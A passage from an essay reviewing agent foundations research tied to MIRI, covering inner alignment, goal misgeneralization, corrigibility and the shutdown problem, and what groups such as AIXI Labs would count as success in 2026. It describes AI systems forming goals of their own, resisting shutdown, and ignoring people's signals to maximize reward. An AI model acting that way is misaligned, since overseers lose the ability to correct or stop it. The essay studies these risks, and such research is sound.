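The reader who had pressed for examples objected that the early work on deception and Goodhart's law wasn't mathematical. Manheim thought the reader was using "mathematical" too narrowly, but was happy to call the work foundational conceptual research.

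Citations support Manheim's broader claim in at least two cases. In 2018, MIRI announced a forthcoming paper on inner alignment alongside recent examples of its agent foundations work. The paper, by Evan Hubinger and four others, including Garrabrant, came out in 2019 as *Risks from Learned Optimization*. It is about how training might produce a system with a goal of its own. Lauro Langosco and colleagues cited it in 2022, when they demonstrated goal misgeneralization in a video game. They trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent tended to run past it to the end of the level.

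The other case is corrigibility. In their 2017 paper on the off-switch game, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley cite MIRI's *Corrigibility* as an early attempt to formalize the problem. They describe utility indifference, then propose making the agent uncertain about what people want instead. Cullen and colleagues continue this line of research in their recent experiments, which train agents using Thornley's answer to the shutdown problem.

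MIRI influenced other researchers in both cases, but neither vindicates the part of the research that Dewey doubted. He had noticed in 2017 that corrigibility was attracting much more interest from AI researchers than MIRI's theory of ideal reasoning. Hubinger's paper argues mainly in prose. In these cases, other people took a clearly described problem from MIRI and worked on it with their own methods. A citation also can't show whether they would have found the problem without MIRI.

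Manheim didn't claim that the theory had already made AI safer, and he thought it unlikely to do so directly within a few years. He argued that timelines are uncertain, and that methods good enough for the first very capable AIs may fail for much stronger ones. A mathematician in the same discussion described alignment as a series of waves, the first being to get chatbots not to say offensive things. In later waves, everyday intuition may be as little help as it is in quantum physics, and abstract theory may be one of the few guides left. This is a reason to keep some people working on the theory, but the expected benefit doesn't yet count as progress.

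### What the groups active in 2026 would count as success

AIXI Labs, which describes itself as a small London nonprofit, has been the most explicit about what it wants to achieve. It plans to prove results about idealized agents and then apply the best ideas to agents built from language models, which is close to what Dewey and the Tokyo lecturer wanted. Its founder, Cole Wyeth, works with Aram Ebtekar and Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI.

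AIXI Labs has two main goals. The first is a theory of learning that explains modern machine learning, covers the risk of losing control of AI, and makes surprising predictions that experiments confirm. The group hopes such a theory would persuade leading scientists, sooner than ordinary research would, that superintelligence is dangerous. The second is to develop safer agents, based on Michael Cohen's cautious versions of AIXI, and get the leading AI companies to adopt the methods. The group thinks this goal is plausible only if there is somewhat more time than many people expect and alignment turns out to be easy.

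People outside the group could recognize success at either goal, but failure would be harder to spot. AIXI Labs expects more research to make the dangers easier to see and promises to publish contrary findings, but it doesn't name a result that would lead it to give up on AIXI as a model.

One critic sees little reason to believe that AI systems trained by today's methods will become more like AIXI as they improve, because AIXI tries to maximize its reward, whereas developers use reward as a signal to bring out the behaviour they want. The critic suggested that a convincing demonstration of such a trend would be a series of agents that starts with ones like today's, gets steadily better at working out what people want, and ends with one that ignores people's signals as AIXI would. If researchers looked hard for such a series and couldn't find one, that would count against AIXI as a model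 of future AI systems.

Other groups have less explicit tests. For Altair's group, Dovetail, the obvious test is whether it produces the predictions Showell asked to see. Sam Eisenstat, at Resolution, published further research directions for a theory of concepts called condensation in July 2026, and Kosoy's third paper on sequence prediction followed in September. For tiling, one researcher who has lost interest in approaches based on Löb's theorem wants to prove that safety properties survive self-modification, using assumptions that are as reasonable as possible. The next step would be to check what happens when those assumptions are slightly wrong. An agent that lost its safety properties in that case would be a clear failure.

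Wyeth has already changed his research direction because his view of what language models wouldn't be able to do hasn't predicted their progress well. He now thinks superintelligence may arrive quite soon, and is moving from curiosity-driven agent foundations research towards more direct work on safety.
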